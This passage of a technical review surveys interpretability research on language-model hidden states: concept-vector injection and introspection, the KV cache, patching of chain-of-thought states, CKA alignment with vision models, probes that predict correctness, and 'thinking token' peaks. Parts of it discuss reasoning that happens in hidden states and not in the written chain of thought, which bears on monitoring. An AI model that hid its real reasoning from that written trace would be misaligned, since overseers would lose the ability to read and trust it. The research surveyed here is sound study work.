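An injected vector might simply make the model agree with anything. The researchers checked this with 34 unrelated questions of four kinds. Answers to questions with an obvious answer, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment or whether water consists of hydrogen and oxygen, shifted by less than 0.2 percentage points. Answers on matters of opinion, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, shifted by up to 8.0 points. Answers to questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, shifted by up to 25.8 points. Under the same description of the procedure, the answer to the question about injected thoughts shifted by up to 39.1 points, but in several conditions the answers to questions that people often get wrong shifted more.

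Random vectors of the same length as the concept vectors had much less effect. They raised "yes" by an average of 0.24 points over 16 prompts, compared with 21.1 points for the concept vectors. On one outlier prompt, the random vectors raised "yes" by 10.9 points and the concept vectors raised it by 45.1.

They also asked the model which concept they had injected. They gave it a numbered list of the nine concepts, shuffled between trials, and read its choice of number from layer 62. Under the best prompt, the choice carried 1.66 bits of information about the concept, out of a possible 3.17. The model picked programming 99.9% of the time when it was the injected concept, death 89% and truth 86%, but never picked cats or bread when they were injected. Some of this success comes from the model's tendency to pick certain concepts regardless of which one was injected. Under the prompt that gave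 the 39.9% result, it picked programming in 43% of all trials. Love is a fairer example, since the model chose it 39% of the time when it was injected and 5% of the time overall.

Two larger models also responded to injection, but the introspection document had opposite effects on them. The table gives balanced accuracy with the accurate description.

| Model | No document | Introspection document |
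|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 50.1% | 69.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.2% | 37.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 55% | 88.6% |

Llama's score collapsed because, after reading the document, it answered "yes" in 97% of trials without an injection. In the 32B model, prompts that improved detection also tended to improve identification of the concept (correlation 0.68). The larger models showed no significant correlation, so it's doubtful that a single ability underlies both.

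Whether this counts as introspection is a separate dispute. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues don't claim that the model monitors its own states. They allow that it may be picking up a general sign that something earlier is unusual, together with a concept that has persisted. Under either explanation, something besides the text carries over between steps. Even the awkward result about snakes' eyelids supports this, because the text was the same and the altered cache changed the answer.

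### How the two views fit

The injection experiment makes the cache differ from what the text alone would produce. If the software had deleted the cache after the first exchange and recomputed it from the text, the injected concept would have been lost. The experiment therefore shows that later steps use information in the cache that can't be recomputed from the text, but not that the cache contains such information without an injection.

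In ordinary running, the cache $K_k$ after step $k$ is a function of the text and the weights:

$$K_k = g(S_k;\ \text{weights})$$

Apart from rounding, then, Levy and colleagues are right that the cache adds no memory.

But a function of the text can still hold results that the text does not state. The number 8,633 determines its prime factors, 89 and 97, so a note listing them adds nothing that someone couldn't work out from the number. The note is still useful to anyone who needs the factors and has little time. Similarly, a transformer layer has one round of computation, which it can apply to results that lower layers produced at earlier positions.

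The whiteboard comparison leaves this out. To match a transformer, the person in the room would have to repeat exactly the same thoughts from every earlier visit each time they returned, then use those thoughts to choose the next word. The cache stores the model's earlier intermediate results so that it doesn't have to recompute them. With or without the cache, the model can use those results, including information that never appeared in the text.

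Experiments with filler tokens show this in unmodified models. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) found that inserting a fixed sequence of irrelevant tokens improved performance. The sequence was the same for every question, so it couldn't contain hints. The most helpful filler varied by model. The paper cautions that extra tokens also change positions and attention patterns, so the gain may not all come from extra computation.

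*Reading Between the Dots* (2026) examined the hidden states at filler tokens. In one task, the model had to add two numbers that it knew as facts. The logit lens decoded the first number early in the run of filler, the second later, and the sum in the late layers just before the answer. Across two models and four kinds of task, the intermediate value was among the top two decoded tokens in 35% to 85% of examples. The paper also reports that these positions causally carry information about the task. The question and the filler dots determine these hidden states, but the steps of the calculation appear only in the hidden states and not in the text.

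The text and current weights do not determine the cache if someone switches off a steering vector halfway through a conversation, or changes the model while the software keeps the old cache. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also tested a change of model, building the first exchange's cache with a differently fine-tuned copy. The switch raised "yes" on the question about injection by only 0.8 points on average, compared with 11.9 points on the matters of opinion, so they did not count it as detection.

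### Changing a number in the written working

When a model writes out its reasoning, the text and the hidden states behind it usually agree, so it is hard to tell which one later steps rely on. Researchers can separate their effects by changing one and leaving the other alone.

In *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025) fine-tuned a small model, Qwen-2.5-1.5B, to solve two kinds of problem with written steps: multiplying multi-digit numbers by the school method, and finding the path with the largest sum through a grid of numbers, moving only right or down. The model learned both with high accuracy. For multiplication, it did as well or better when the researchers removed the words from the written steps and left only numbers and symbols.

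To test whether the model used the written numbers, researchers took its working for a problem, replaced one number with a random one, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. They counted the intervention as successful if the final answer was what the method would give with the altered number. In one example, the model was multiplying 8,493 by 7, which is 59,451. When the researchers changed a carried 2 to a 4, the model wrote 59,471.

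For four-digit multiplication, 7,383 of 9,999 interventions (74%) succeeded, a lower rate than on the grid problems. Of the 2,616 failures, 1,291 were shortcuts, mostly where one factor was 0 or 1. For instance, when multiplying 7,967 by 1,000, the model copied 7,967 and ignored a carry that the researchers had changed from 0 to 9. Another 767 failures were errors in adding the partial products. These errors don't mean that the model ignored the altered number, so 74% probably understates how often the number had its effect.

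Altering the number left the earlier tokens and their hidden states unchanged, including the state from which the model had predicted the original number. Later steps could in principle have used the original value from that state, but they mostly used the written one. However, Zhu and colleagues had trained this model to follow a single written procedure for each task, which is the setting most favourable to that outcome. The shortcuts also support Levy and colleagues' warning about completeness, because even in this setting some of the written steps played no part in producing the answer.

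### Moving a hidden state without its words

Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, did the reverse and moved a hidden state without its text. They had Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B answer each of the 1,319 school maths problems in the GSM8K test set twice, once when prompted to reason step by step and once when prompted to give only the final number. Llama got 84.6% right with reasoning and 8.7% without, and Qwen got 89.2% and 19.8%.

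The researchers then used activation patching. They copied the hidden state at one token and one layer of the written reasoning into the direct-answer run for the same problem, at the same layer and the last position of the prompt, and let the model continue from there. They repeated this for every token of the reasoning and about half of the layers.

At least one patch led to the correct answer for 99.5% of the problems with Llama and 99.7% with Qwen. These figures are less impressive than they sound because each problem allowed a very large number of attempts. In a sample of 100 problems, about 65,000 patches succeeded, or about 650 per problem. Individual patches succeeded only 18% to 33% of the time for Llama, depending on the layer, and 24% to 35% for Qwen. For Llama, that is still well above the 8.7% success rate without a patch, though the margin is smaller for Qwen.

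As a control, the researchers replaced each hidden state in that sample's successful patches with a random vector of the same length. The answer was still correct in 20.7% of cases, so the disturbance alone explains about a fifth of the successes. The rest depend on the content of the hidden state.

The detailed results suggest that the content is at least partly something other than the solution to the problem, although the paper's title suggests it is the solution. If the hidden states contained a worked-out answer, those near the end of the reasoning and at the results of calculations should do best. But in Mehrafarin and colleagues' tests on Llama, patches from the first quarter of the reasoning succeeded 33.6% of the time, compared with 22.0% for the last quarter. Patches from verbs succeeded 41.8% of the time, compared with 19.2% for patches from the results of calculations.

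What the model wrote after a patch helps to explain this. It often started to write steps even though the prompt told it not to. It was right 62.5% of the time when it wrote out full reasoning, but only 10.8% of the time when it gave just a final answer. In one problem, a plane covers 1,200 miles in 3 hours, and the model has to find how many additional hours it needs for another 2,000 miles. In the original reasoning, the model found 5 hours, wrongly subtracted 3 and answered 2. After a patch from the word "Rate", it recalculated the speed and answered 5. The direct-answer run still had the question in its cache, so the model could solve the problem again once the patch had led it to work in steps. A patch from the reasoning on a different problem would be a better control, because it could carry the tendency to write steps but none of this problem's numbers.

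There is some evidence that late hidden states carry the answer itself. Among replies that gave only a final answer, patches from the last quarter of the reasoning led to the right answer 15.3% of the time, compared with 8% to 9% for the other three quarters. This effect is much weaker than the headline figure of 99.5%.

A follow-up, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, extended the method to 25 tasks with the same two models. They patched from three late layers and sorted the hidden states by whether the patch led to the right answer. On average 17% did in Llama and 28% in Qwen. For each question they averaged the successful states ($c^+$) and the failed ones ($c^-$) and combined them into a direction:

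$$d \propto c^+ - 0.5\, c^-$$

They then turned the last hidden state of the direct-answer prompt to point along $d$, keeping its length the same. Llama's average accuracy rose from 46% to 85%, and Qwen's from 52% to 86%. With written reasoning, the models scored lower (69% and 77%) and wrote 197 and 245 tokens per question instead of about 19.

These accuracy figures are much weaker evidence than they appear, because the researchers used the correct answers to decide which states counted as successful. On a yes-or-no question, any state that pushes the model towards "yes" counts as successful when the answer is "yes", so the direction can pass on the correct answer even if the model never worked it out. When Mehrafarin and Konstas averaged the directions over all the questions in a task, the gain disappeared. Accuracy was 46% for Llama and 50% for Qwen, even on the questions used to build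 the average. They also trained a program to predict the direction from the direct-answer prompt alone, but its predictions left accuracy the same as with no intervention.

The arithmetic tasks are more informative, because a general push is less likely to produce the right number than the right "yes" or "no". On GSM8K, Llama with its directions applied roughly matched its accuracy with full reasoning by writing out short calculations, averaging 39 tokens per question against 179 for full reasoning. Changing one hidden state was enough to start the calculation, but the model still wrote the intermediate steps as tokens.

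## Do hidden states change as an answer is written?

Tracking how hidden states change during an answer requires a measure that stays the same at every position. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle*, Wang and colleagues used a separate vision model as the reference. At each position of the answer, they measured how closely the grouping of captions in the language model's hidden states matched the vision model's grouping of the corresponding pictures.

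### Comparing captions with pictures

The researchers used 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. They gave each caption to Qwen3-14B, a text-only model, with the instruction "Imagine what it would look like to see:", and had it write 128 tokens. They saved the final-layer hidden state at each token. They also used DINOv2, a vision model trained only on images, to turn each image into one vector.

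Position 50, for example, has 1,024 hidden states, one from each answer. The researchers rescaled them to the same length and took the dot product of every pair, which gives a table $K$ of how similar the captions are at that point. The pictures give a table $L$ of the same size. Because $L$ never changes, any rise in agreement between $K$ and $L$ from position 50 to position 60 must come from the language model's states.

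Their measure of agreement is centred kernel alignment, where "kernel" is the name for such a table of similarities. Centring subtracts from each entry the mean of its row and the mean of its column, and adds back the mean of the whole table:

$$K^c_{ij} = K_{ij} - \bar K_{i\cdot} - \bar K_{\cdot j} + \bar K$$

The score multiplies the two centred tables entry by entry, adds up the products and divides by the size of the tables:

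$$\mathrm{CKA}(K,L) = \frac{\sum_{ij} K^c_{ij}\,L^c_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij} (K^c_{ij})^2\ \sum_{ij} (L^c_{ij})^2}}$$

Suppose there are only three captions: a closed power station, an old factory and a plate of fried rice. The vision model gives the station and the factory the same vector, and the rice a vector at right angles to it. Then

$$L = \begin{pmatrix}1&1&0\\1&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad L^c = \frac{1}{9}\begin{pmatrix}2&2&-4\\2&2&-4\\-4&-4&8\end{pmatrix}$$

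The score depends on how the language model's states group the same three items:

| Language model's vectors | Score |
|---|---|
| Station and factory identical, rice at right angles | 1 |
| Station and rice identical, factory at right angles | 0.25 |
| All three at right angles to each other | 0.71 |

The vectors in the last row contain no information about which captions are alike, yet they score 0.71. This is because every item is perfectly similar to itself in both tables, and the formula counts these diagonal entries as agreement.

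Long random vectors are nearly at right angles to each other, so in practice two unrelated models can look like that last row. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, quote an approximation for the score of two unrelated random sets with $N$ items and vectors of length $P_1$ and $P_2$, which simplifies to

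$$\sqrt{\frac{P_1}{P_1+N+1}\cdot\frac{P_2}{P_2+N+1}}$$

With 1,024 items and 1,024 entries per vector on both sides, this is about 0.5, and it approaches 1 as the vectors get longer. Murphy and colleagues also compared vision networks with magnetic recordings of brain activity in people looking at pictures. When they shuffled the recordings so that none was paired with its own picture, the ordinary score stayed the same.

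The debiased form sets the diagonal to zero and adjusts the centring to the entries that remain. For $i \neq j$,

$$K^U_{ij} = K_{ij} - \frac{1}{n-2}\sum_{l} K_{il} - \frac{1}{n-2}\sum_{l} K_{lj} + \frac{1}{(n-1)(n-2)}\sum_{k,l} K_{kl}$$

Unrelated sets then score about zero, and the score can be negative. (With three items every entry is zero, so the toy case has to use the ordinary form.) Wang and colleagues use the debiased form for all their main results. In their data, adding noise or mismatching captions and pictures raised the ordinary score, whereas a useful measure should fall.

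### Four phases

One of the captions is "Poolbeg generating station after being closed down". Qwen's answer starts with "Okay, the user wants to imagine", which would suit any caption, and then repeats the caption. It continues with a sentence about recalling information about Poolbeg, then describes it as a power station in Dublin, probably gas-fired, that closed in 2017. Wang and colleagues find the same sequence across the sample and name its phases generic preamble, repetition of the prompt, recall, and caption-specific response.

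Alignment changes systematically along this sequence and rises as the text turns to the subject of the caption. Some of the sharpest changes occur at stock phrases that contain no information about the scene, and inserting one such phrase by hand also produced a spike. Spikes in alignment tend to occur where the hidden-state vectors are longer, although the rescaling removes length from the comparison.

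Sampling changes the wording of the answers from run to run but barely changes the curve. Across five random seeds, the standard deviation of the score averaged 0.0048 and never exceeded 0.0096, partly because of averaging over 1,024 answers. All five runs used the same captions, so they don't show whether a different set would give the same curve. Alignment also improved as more generated states were averaged in tests with other language models, answers of up to 512 tokens and three other vision models.

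The name of the fourth phase is a slight overstatement. In the Poolbeg example, the model reaches the 128-token limit before describing anything visible. By then it has written about the station's location, its fuel and the year it closed, and has just returned to the question of its appearance. If other answers are similar, the later states align better with the pictures because the text has become specific, and only partly because it has become visual.

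### Prompt states against generated states

The hidden states from the generated text align with the pictures better than those from the prompt, even though the prompt already contains the caption. The average of the generated states scores 0.410, compared with 0.184 for the average of the prompt states.

Wang and colleagues also ran a ranking test. For each caption, they ranked the other 1,023 by vector similarity and noted the position of the first one whose picture was among the ten nearest to that caption's own. Its mean position was 21st using averaged generated states and 34th using averaged caption states, compared with about 93rd for a random order. Generated states did better only when averaged over the whole answer; the state at the last generated token alone did worse (65th) than the state at the last caption token (44th).

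Two features of the comparison favour the generated states. First, because of the causal mask, most prompt states come from positions where the model has not yet reached the end of the caption, while every generated state has access to all of it. This can't be the whole explanation, since the last few prompt positions also have access to nearly all of the caption but do only about as well as the prompt average. Second, the choice of layer may matter more. The scores come from the final layer, where generated states do well, but prompt states align best at intermediate layers, so they can score higher than 0.184. *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (Wang, Isola and Cheung, 2025), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, averaged over all layers and still found that generated states aligned better with a vision model. It therefore seems likely that generated states do align better,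 but the factor of two is less certain.

### What three kinds of shuffling rule out

A curve could rise along the answer for uninteresting reasons, so Wang and colleagues tested for several of them by scrambling one thing at a time.

They first shuffled the hidden states within each answer after the model had computed them. This left the average over all 128 states unchanged, but the phases disappeared and the running average no longer climbed in the same way. The shape of the curve therefore depends on where the states occur in the answer, not just on how many are averaged.

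In another test they shuffled the generated tokens and ran the scrambled text through the model again, so that it computed new states for the same words. Alignment fell but stayed above chance. A jumble that contains "Dublin", "power" and "station" still gives the model a good deal of information about the scene, so much of the score depends on vocabulary. The fall shows that word order also contributes.

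Finally, they kept the answers the same but matched each caption with another caption's picture. Alignment fell to the level of unrelated tables. The original alignment therefore can't be explained by the two sets of vectors merely having similar overall shapes, or by averaging that produces agreement with anything.

None of the three tests separates the effect of writing from the effect of having more relevant text in the context. The words a model writes about Poolbeg would presumably also help if someone else had supplied them.

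### What an alignment score leaves out

Alignment is a score for a whole sample. One answer contributes 1,023 of the 523,776 pairs of captions, or 0.2%, so a completely false description of one picture would barely change the score. Wang and colleagues say that it reflects average consistency with the reference, not the correctness of any particular answer. The same is true of their tests on mathematics and science questions, where the reference vectors come from worked solutions. A high score there means that problems with similar solutions have similar hidden states, which could be true even if the model gets many of them wrong.

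The score also depends on which model the hidden state is compared with, and it can rise for one model while falling for another. In the 2025 paper, Wang and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B either to see or to hear what a caption describes. Asking it to see raised alignment with the vision model and lowered alignment with a model trained on sounds, and asking it to hear had the opposite effect.

Some changes don't affect the score. If every hidden state in the sample rotated in the same way, their similarities to each other would stay the same, and so would the score. A flat stretch of the curve therefore doesn't mean that the states have stopped changing.

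Comparisons between models need even more care. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that wider models score higher on common measures even when there is no real similarity, and that deeper models do too if researchers report the best score from all pairs of layers. The paper recommends shuffling the pairs many times and treating the resulting scores as the zero point. After this correction, much of the reported convergence between vision and language models disappeared on measures that use the whole table of similarities, but agreement about near neighbours remained. These biases are less of a concern when comparing 0.410 with 0.184, because both figures come from the same layer of the same model and use the debiased form.

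Counting shared near neighbours gives a more concrete idea of the agreement. With ten neighbours among 1,024 items, the overlap expected by chance is $10/1023$, or about 1%, according to the formula in Gröger and colleagues' paper. Qwen's averaged generated states reach 15%. On average, about one and a half of the ten captions nearest to a given one are also among the ten nearest by picture, which is far above chance but far from complete agreement.

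### Predicting success from hidden states

Unlike alignment, probes give a separate result for each answer. In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Chechik and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's hidden states could be used to predict in advance whether its written reasoning would end in the right answer. They had Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B solve problems from three mathematics collections. For each model and collection, they assembled 10,000 training problems and 1,000 test problems, half of which the model had solved correctly. They then trained a small neural network to predict success from the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. For comparison, they trained BERT, an older language model, to make the same prediction from the text alone.

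Guessing gives 50% in every row of this table:

| Model and problems | Text alone, before writing | Hidden state, before writing | Hidden state, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, algebra (AQuA) | 53.5% | 60.0% | 69.4% |
| Llama, olympiad | 69.1% | 76.4% | 75.9% |
| Llama, school exams | 66.2% | 69.1% | 70.9% |
| Mistral, algebra (AQuA) | 60.1% | 64.7% | 80.2% |
| Mistral, olympiad | 68.8% | 71.8% | 75.9% |
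| Mistral, school exams | 65.5% | 67.1% | 71.4% |

The hidden states contain the signal before the model writes its first token. Much of that signal is also in the wording of the question, since hidden states beat the text alone by only 1.6 to 7.3 points. With 1,000 test problems, each figure can vary by a point or two by chance, and the researchers report results from the best-performing layer, which slightly inflates the hidden states' scores.

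Writing the answer improves the prediction less than one might expect. For Llama, the prediction was no better at the end than at the start on olympiad problems, and it gained less than two points on school exams. The largest gain, for Mistral on algebra, came almost entirely in the last tenth of the answer, where accuracy rose from 67.4% to 80.2%. By then the text itself contained clues, because Mistral often wrote that the options must contain a mistake when it got a problem wrong. BERT could use those clues too (71.8%).

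A probe could predict whether a model will solve a problem by detecting how hard the question is, even if the model has not solved it yet. Afzal and colleagues tested whether Llama already had an answer by interrupting it and demanding one at once. On olympiad problems, 30% of the way through, only 21 of 100 interrupted answers matched the one the model gave when allowed to finish. Even at 99%, only 57 did. So the early states that predicted success with about 76% accuracy mostly did not contain an answer the model could state on request, although the blunt instruction to stop probably made it do worse.

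Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, studied answers the model had already reached. Reasoning models often try several approaches to a problem and reach an intermediate answer with each. The researchers split the reasoning wherever a word like "wait" or "alternatively" marked a new approach, had another model judge each intermediate answer, and trained a probe on the final-layer state at the end of each segment.

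For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the probe correctly classified 80% of the intermediate answers as right or wrong on the MATH competition problems and 77% on GSM8K. About 77% of the MATH answers in the training data were right, so labeling every MATH answer right would have done nearly as well. On AIME, a harder competition, the probe reached 85%. But based on its other error rates, only about one test answer in eight was right, so labeling every answer wrong would have scored about 88%.

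A better measure is the AUC, the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The probe reached 0.84 on MATH, 0.82 on GSM8K, 0.80 on AIME and 0.67 on logic puzzles, so the hidden states contain information about correctness. A probe trained on GSM8K still reached 0.80 on MATH but fell close to chance on the logic puzzles (0.56), which suggests that it had learned something about mathematical working more than a general sign of correctness.

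To find out how early this signal appears, Zhang and colleagues applied the method to paragraphs before the intermediate answer. Accuracy was 65% a tenth of the way through a stretch, 69% at the midpoint, 74% at the 95% point and 79% at the end. Most of the improvement came at the very beginning and the very end. Always guessing "right" would score 77%, which is higher than every figure before the end, so the accuracies are better evidence of how the signal changes than of how strong it is.

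The signal is still useful in practice. When the researchers stopped the model as soon as the probe was confident in an answer, the model wrote about 24% fewer tokens and its accuracy fell from 88.6% to 88.2%. Without early stopping, the model kept writing after its hidden states indicated that it could stop.

### New information or easier reading?

Wang and colleagues conclude that generation makes the content of a caption easier to recover. In one sense this is all generation can do, because the prompt, the weights and the random draws together determine every later hidden state. The fact that Poolbeg is in Dublin, for example, is in the weights even though it isn't in the caption. It is still unclear whether the model has worked something out by the time it finishes reading the prompt or does so only as it writes.

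For the captions, much of the change seems to be in emphasis. The 2025 paper by Wang and colleagues gives the example of "Nasi goreng Pattaya", fried rice in an omelette. With a neutral prompt, the model wrote about the dish's origin, and the captions with the closest hidden states included ones about a lizard from Sri Lanka and a cultural centre in South Korea. When asked to see the dish, the model wrote about rice, omelette and toppings, and the closest captions were about other plates of food. In both cases the model surely had the information that nasi goreng is food, but writing about the dish's appearance made the model's hidden states group the captions by appearance.

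The generated words themselves account for much of this effect. When the researchers removed the sensory words from the generated text but kept the events, alignment fell. Adding ten random visual words to a caption also lowered alignment, so the details have to fit the scene. Asking Qwen3-14B for a visual reading before questions about captioned pictures raised its accuracy from 64.8% to 67.1%, a small sign that the change also helps the model answer questions.

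Questions with a definite answer allow a more precise test. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict the final choice of two large reasoning models from their hidden states up to a given point. On MMLU, which mostly tests recall, the probes could often predict the answer almost from the start, long before it was clear from the text. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the probes began near chance and improved gradually as the model wrote. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) report that, before a model has written any reasoning, a probe can sometimes predict whether it will call a tool. This early signal affects the decision, since shifting the states along the probe's direction changed it in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the test.

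When an answer takes several dependent steps, it appears late in the hidden states. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had models determine whether a digit occurs an odd or even number of times in a sequence. Their probe's accuracy stayed around 50%, no better than guessing, until the last count, when it passed 90%. *Why2Speak* (2026) found a similar pattern in models deciding whether to act. The AUC for predicting the decision was between 0.64 and 0.68 through the first three quarters of the reasoning, no better than a prediction from the text, and reached 0.976 at the end.

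A jump that late could also occur because the hidden state has to contain the answer word just before the model writes it, whether or not the model has settled on that answer. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this on logic puzzles with several named candidates, using only cases that Qwen3.5-4B got right. Their probe identified the answer 18% of the time, which is chance, sixteen tokens before the conclusion first named it, and 86% of the time one token before. When the model was about to mention a wrong candidate and had not yet named the right one, a probe identified the upcoming name with 97% accuracy but the eventual answer with 22%, close to the 19% expected by chance.

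This didn't hold when Han and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU with a probe that uses all positions so far. There, the final answer was easier to read than the next candidate. The two experiments use different models, tasks and probes, and an attempt at a matched comparison failed, so nobody knows which difference is responsible.

A probe may also find nothing because it is a poor probe, so it helps to check whether the models themselves could answer directly. On the counting task in Xu and colleagues' study, models that had to answer at once did about as well as guessing. On Han and colleagues' puzzles, Llama-3.1-8B scored 17.8% when it answered directly, again no better than chance, and 51.1% after it had written out its reasoning. If the states at the end of the prompt contained the answer, it was in a form that neither the probe nor the model could use.

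## Do particular phrases bring on changes in the hidden states?

Some of the sharp rises in alignment described in the last section occurred at stock phrases such as "Let me recall what I know". Such a phrase could cause a change in the hidden states, result from an earlier change, or coincide with one. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers have inserted such phrases, blocked them, and altered the hidden states just before them.

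### Inserting a recall phrase

Wang and colleagues inserted the phrase "Let me recall what I know" at the start of answers that did not contain it. To get such answers, they switched off Qwen3-14B's thinking mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning first. Its answers then went straight to the subject, and the one about the power station began "Visualizing the Poolbeg Generating Station". Alignment with the vision model, measured at each position, rose sharply at the inserted phrase, before any words about the scene.

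The phrase is the same for every caption, which makes this more informative than a rise at ordinary words. Take one position in the phrase, and split the hidden state for caption $i$ into a part $c$ that all captions share and a part $d_i$ that differs. The similarity of captions $i$ and $j$ is then

$$h_i \cdot h_j = c\cdot c + c\cdot d_i + c\cdot d_j + d_i\cdot d_j$$

Centring the table removes every term that depends on one caption or on none, so only the differences between captions affect the score. This is only approximately true, because the researchers rescale the vectors first. The inserted text is the same for every caption, so the differences must come from the prompt, through attention. At these positions the model gathered information from the captions, much as the date was gathered at "since" in the earlier toy example, and the result grouped the captions somewhat as the vision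 model grouped their pictures.

It is less clear that the meaning of the phrase matters, because Wang and colleagues tested no other phrase of the same length. The spike could instead occur because the model is about to name the subject. A final-layer state mostly serves to predict the next token, and "Let me recall what I know" is naturally followed by "about" and the subject's name. Qwen's own answer with thinking mode on includes "recalling what I know about Poolbeg". To predict that name, the state has to contain information about the subject. If that explains the spike, a phrase such as "This is a picture of" should also produce one, and "Thank you for your question" should not.

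Wang and colleagues also don't report how long the shift lasts. The inserted tokens create new positions, so a high score at those positions doesn't show that anything changed elsewhere. Testing that would require comparing the states at later words, such as "Poolbeg", with and without the phrase before them. The experiment shows that a fixed phrase can make caption information readable at the phrase's own positions, but not that it puts the model into a lasting state of recall.

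*Thinking to Recall* (2026) includes the kind of control that is missing here, but it measures the accuracy of answers, not hidden states. The researchers replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with a short dummy sequence, either once or repeated to the length of the original reasoning. If the repeated version helps, the model benefits from extra positions whatever the words are. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) summarizes the result as showing that both the extra computation and writing down related facts help. It also reports that thinking helps most where models are worst at producing a stored fact directly, even if the question needs no intermediate steps.

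The filler experiments in *Reading Between the Dots* showed that text with no content can also collect information about a question. That paper cites an earlier result in which 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34% on questions that chain three facts. Some of the spike at the recall phrase may therefore occur with many fillers too.

### Information peaks

Qian and colleagues compared the hidden states of reasoning models with the correct answer. They wanted to measure mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Mutual information is hard to compute for vectors with thousands of entries, so they used a substitute, the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion:

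$$\mathrm{HSIC}(X,Y) = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(K_X H K_Y H)}{(n-1)^2}, \qquad K_X[i,j] = \exp\left(-\frac{\|x_i - x_j\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of examples and $H$ is the centring matrix. Up to a constant, this is the numerator of the alignment score from the last section, except that similarity now depends on the distance between two vectors rather than their dot product. The researchers used 100 competition problems from the MATH collection. At each step of the model's reasoning, they compared the final-layer state with the state produced by feeding the reference answer into the same model.

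The measurement has some loose ends. The paper plots separate curves for individual problems and does not explain which vectors then serve as the $n$ examples. Also, the similarities in this formula lie between 0 and 1, which means that the result can't exceed 1, yet the reported averages for the Qwen models go up to 4.04. The published values must include some scaling that the paper leaves out. A constant factor would not affect which steps count as peaks, because the definition is relative. If $Q_1$ and $Q_3$ are the values that a quarter and three quarters of the steps fall below, step $t$ is a peak when

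$$m_t > Q_3 + 1.5\,(Q_3 - Q_1)$$

For example, if the quartiles are 0.10 and 0.14, every step above 0.20 is a peak.

This is a standard rule for spotting outliers, and some steps will meet it by chance. If the values followed a bell curve, about 0.35% of them would meet it, or fewer than two in an answer of 510 tokens. The table gives the average number of peaks that Qian and colleagues found, and how far the peaks are above the median, in units of $Q_3 - Q_1$. The last column is for the corresponding model without reasoning training. Under this rule, a peak will usually be at least 2 units above the median.

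| Reasoning model | Peaks per answer | Share of steps | Height | Height without reasoning training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 2.6 | 0.5% | 2.75 | 2.63 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 24.5 | 4.8% | 4.52 | 3.36 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 18.3 | 3.6% | 3.08 | 2.65 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 10.8 | 2.1% | 2.60 | 2.55 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 16.6 | 3.2% | 3.29 | 2.43 |
| QwQ-32B | 5.4 | 1.1% | not given | not given |

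The Llama models have clear peaks that grew with reasoning training. The smallest Qwen model has hardly more peaks than a bell curve would produce, and the peaks in the 32B Qwen model are almost exactly as high without the training. Average answer lengths were about 490 to 512 tokens, which suggests the researchers capped answers at 512. Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens, so these results probably describe how reasoning begins.

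Qian and colleagues passed each peak state through the model's output step and took the most probable token to find out which words go with the peaks. Common results were "So", "Hmm", "Wait", "Okay", "Let" and "Therefore", though in QwQ-32B they were more often "To", "the", "we" and "Let". The researchers call these thinking tokens. Most of them often open sentences, and the paper doesn't compare how often they occur at peaks and elsewhere, so the peaks might partly mark where new sentences begin.

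Qian and colleagues label a state with the token it is about to produce, so a "Wait" peak comes before the word, and the word can't have caused it. If anything, the state produces the word. Any rise the word caused would have to appear at later steps, but the peaks are isolated and most steps have low, stable values.

Qian and colleagues also prove that a model's chance of error $p_e$ has an upper limit that falls as its states carry more information about the answer $y$:

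$$p_e \le \frac{1}{2}\Big[H(y) - \sum_{j} I(y; h_j \mid h_{<j})\Big]$$

where $H(y)$ is the initial uncertainty about the answer. The sum counts only what each state adds to the states before it. The measured curve counts everything a state contains, so ten peaks could all carry the same information and lower the limit no more than one would. The theorem doesn't show that peaks make a model more accurate.

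They tried to use the peaks by running the hidden state through the same layer twice whenever the model produced a thinking token. This raised R1-Distill-Llama-8B's score on AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, by a fifth, a gain of at most five problems.

### "Wait" in right and wrong answers

If "wait" marked moments when the model is close to the answer, one might expect it more often in successful reasoning. Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Oops, Wait*, found the opposite. At every paragraph break in the reasoning, they recorded the probability of each possible next word, and they averaged these separately for right and wrong answers to mathematics and science questions. These are the averages for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B:

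| Next word | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| "Wait" | 15.40% | 25.75% |
| "Alternatively" | 3.74% | 8.98% |
| "But" | 3.74% | 7.23% |
| "Therefore" | 4.14% | 1.60% |

This doesn't mean that "wait" leads to mistakes. Hard problems probably produce more hesitation and more errors.

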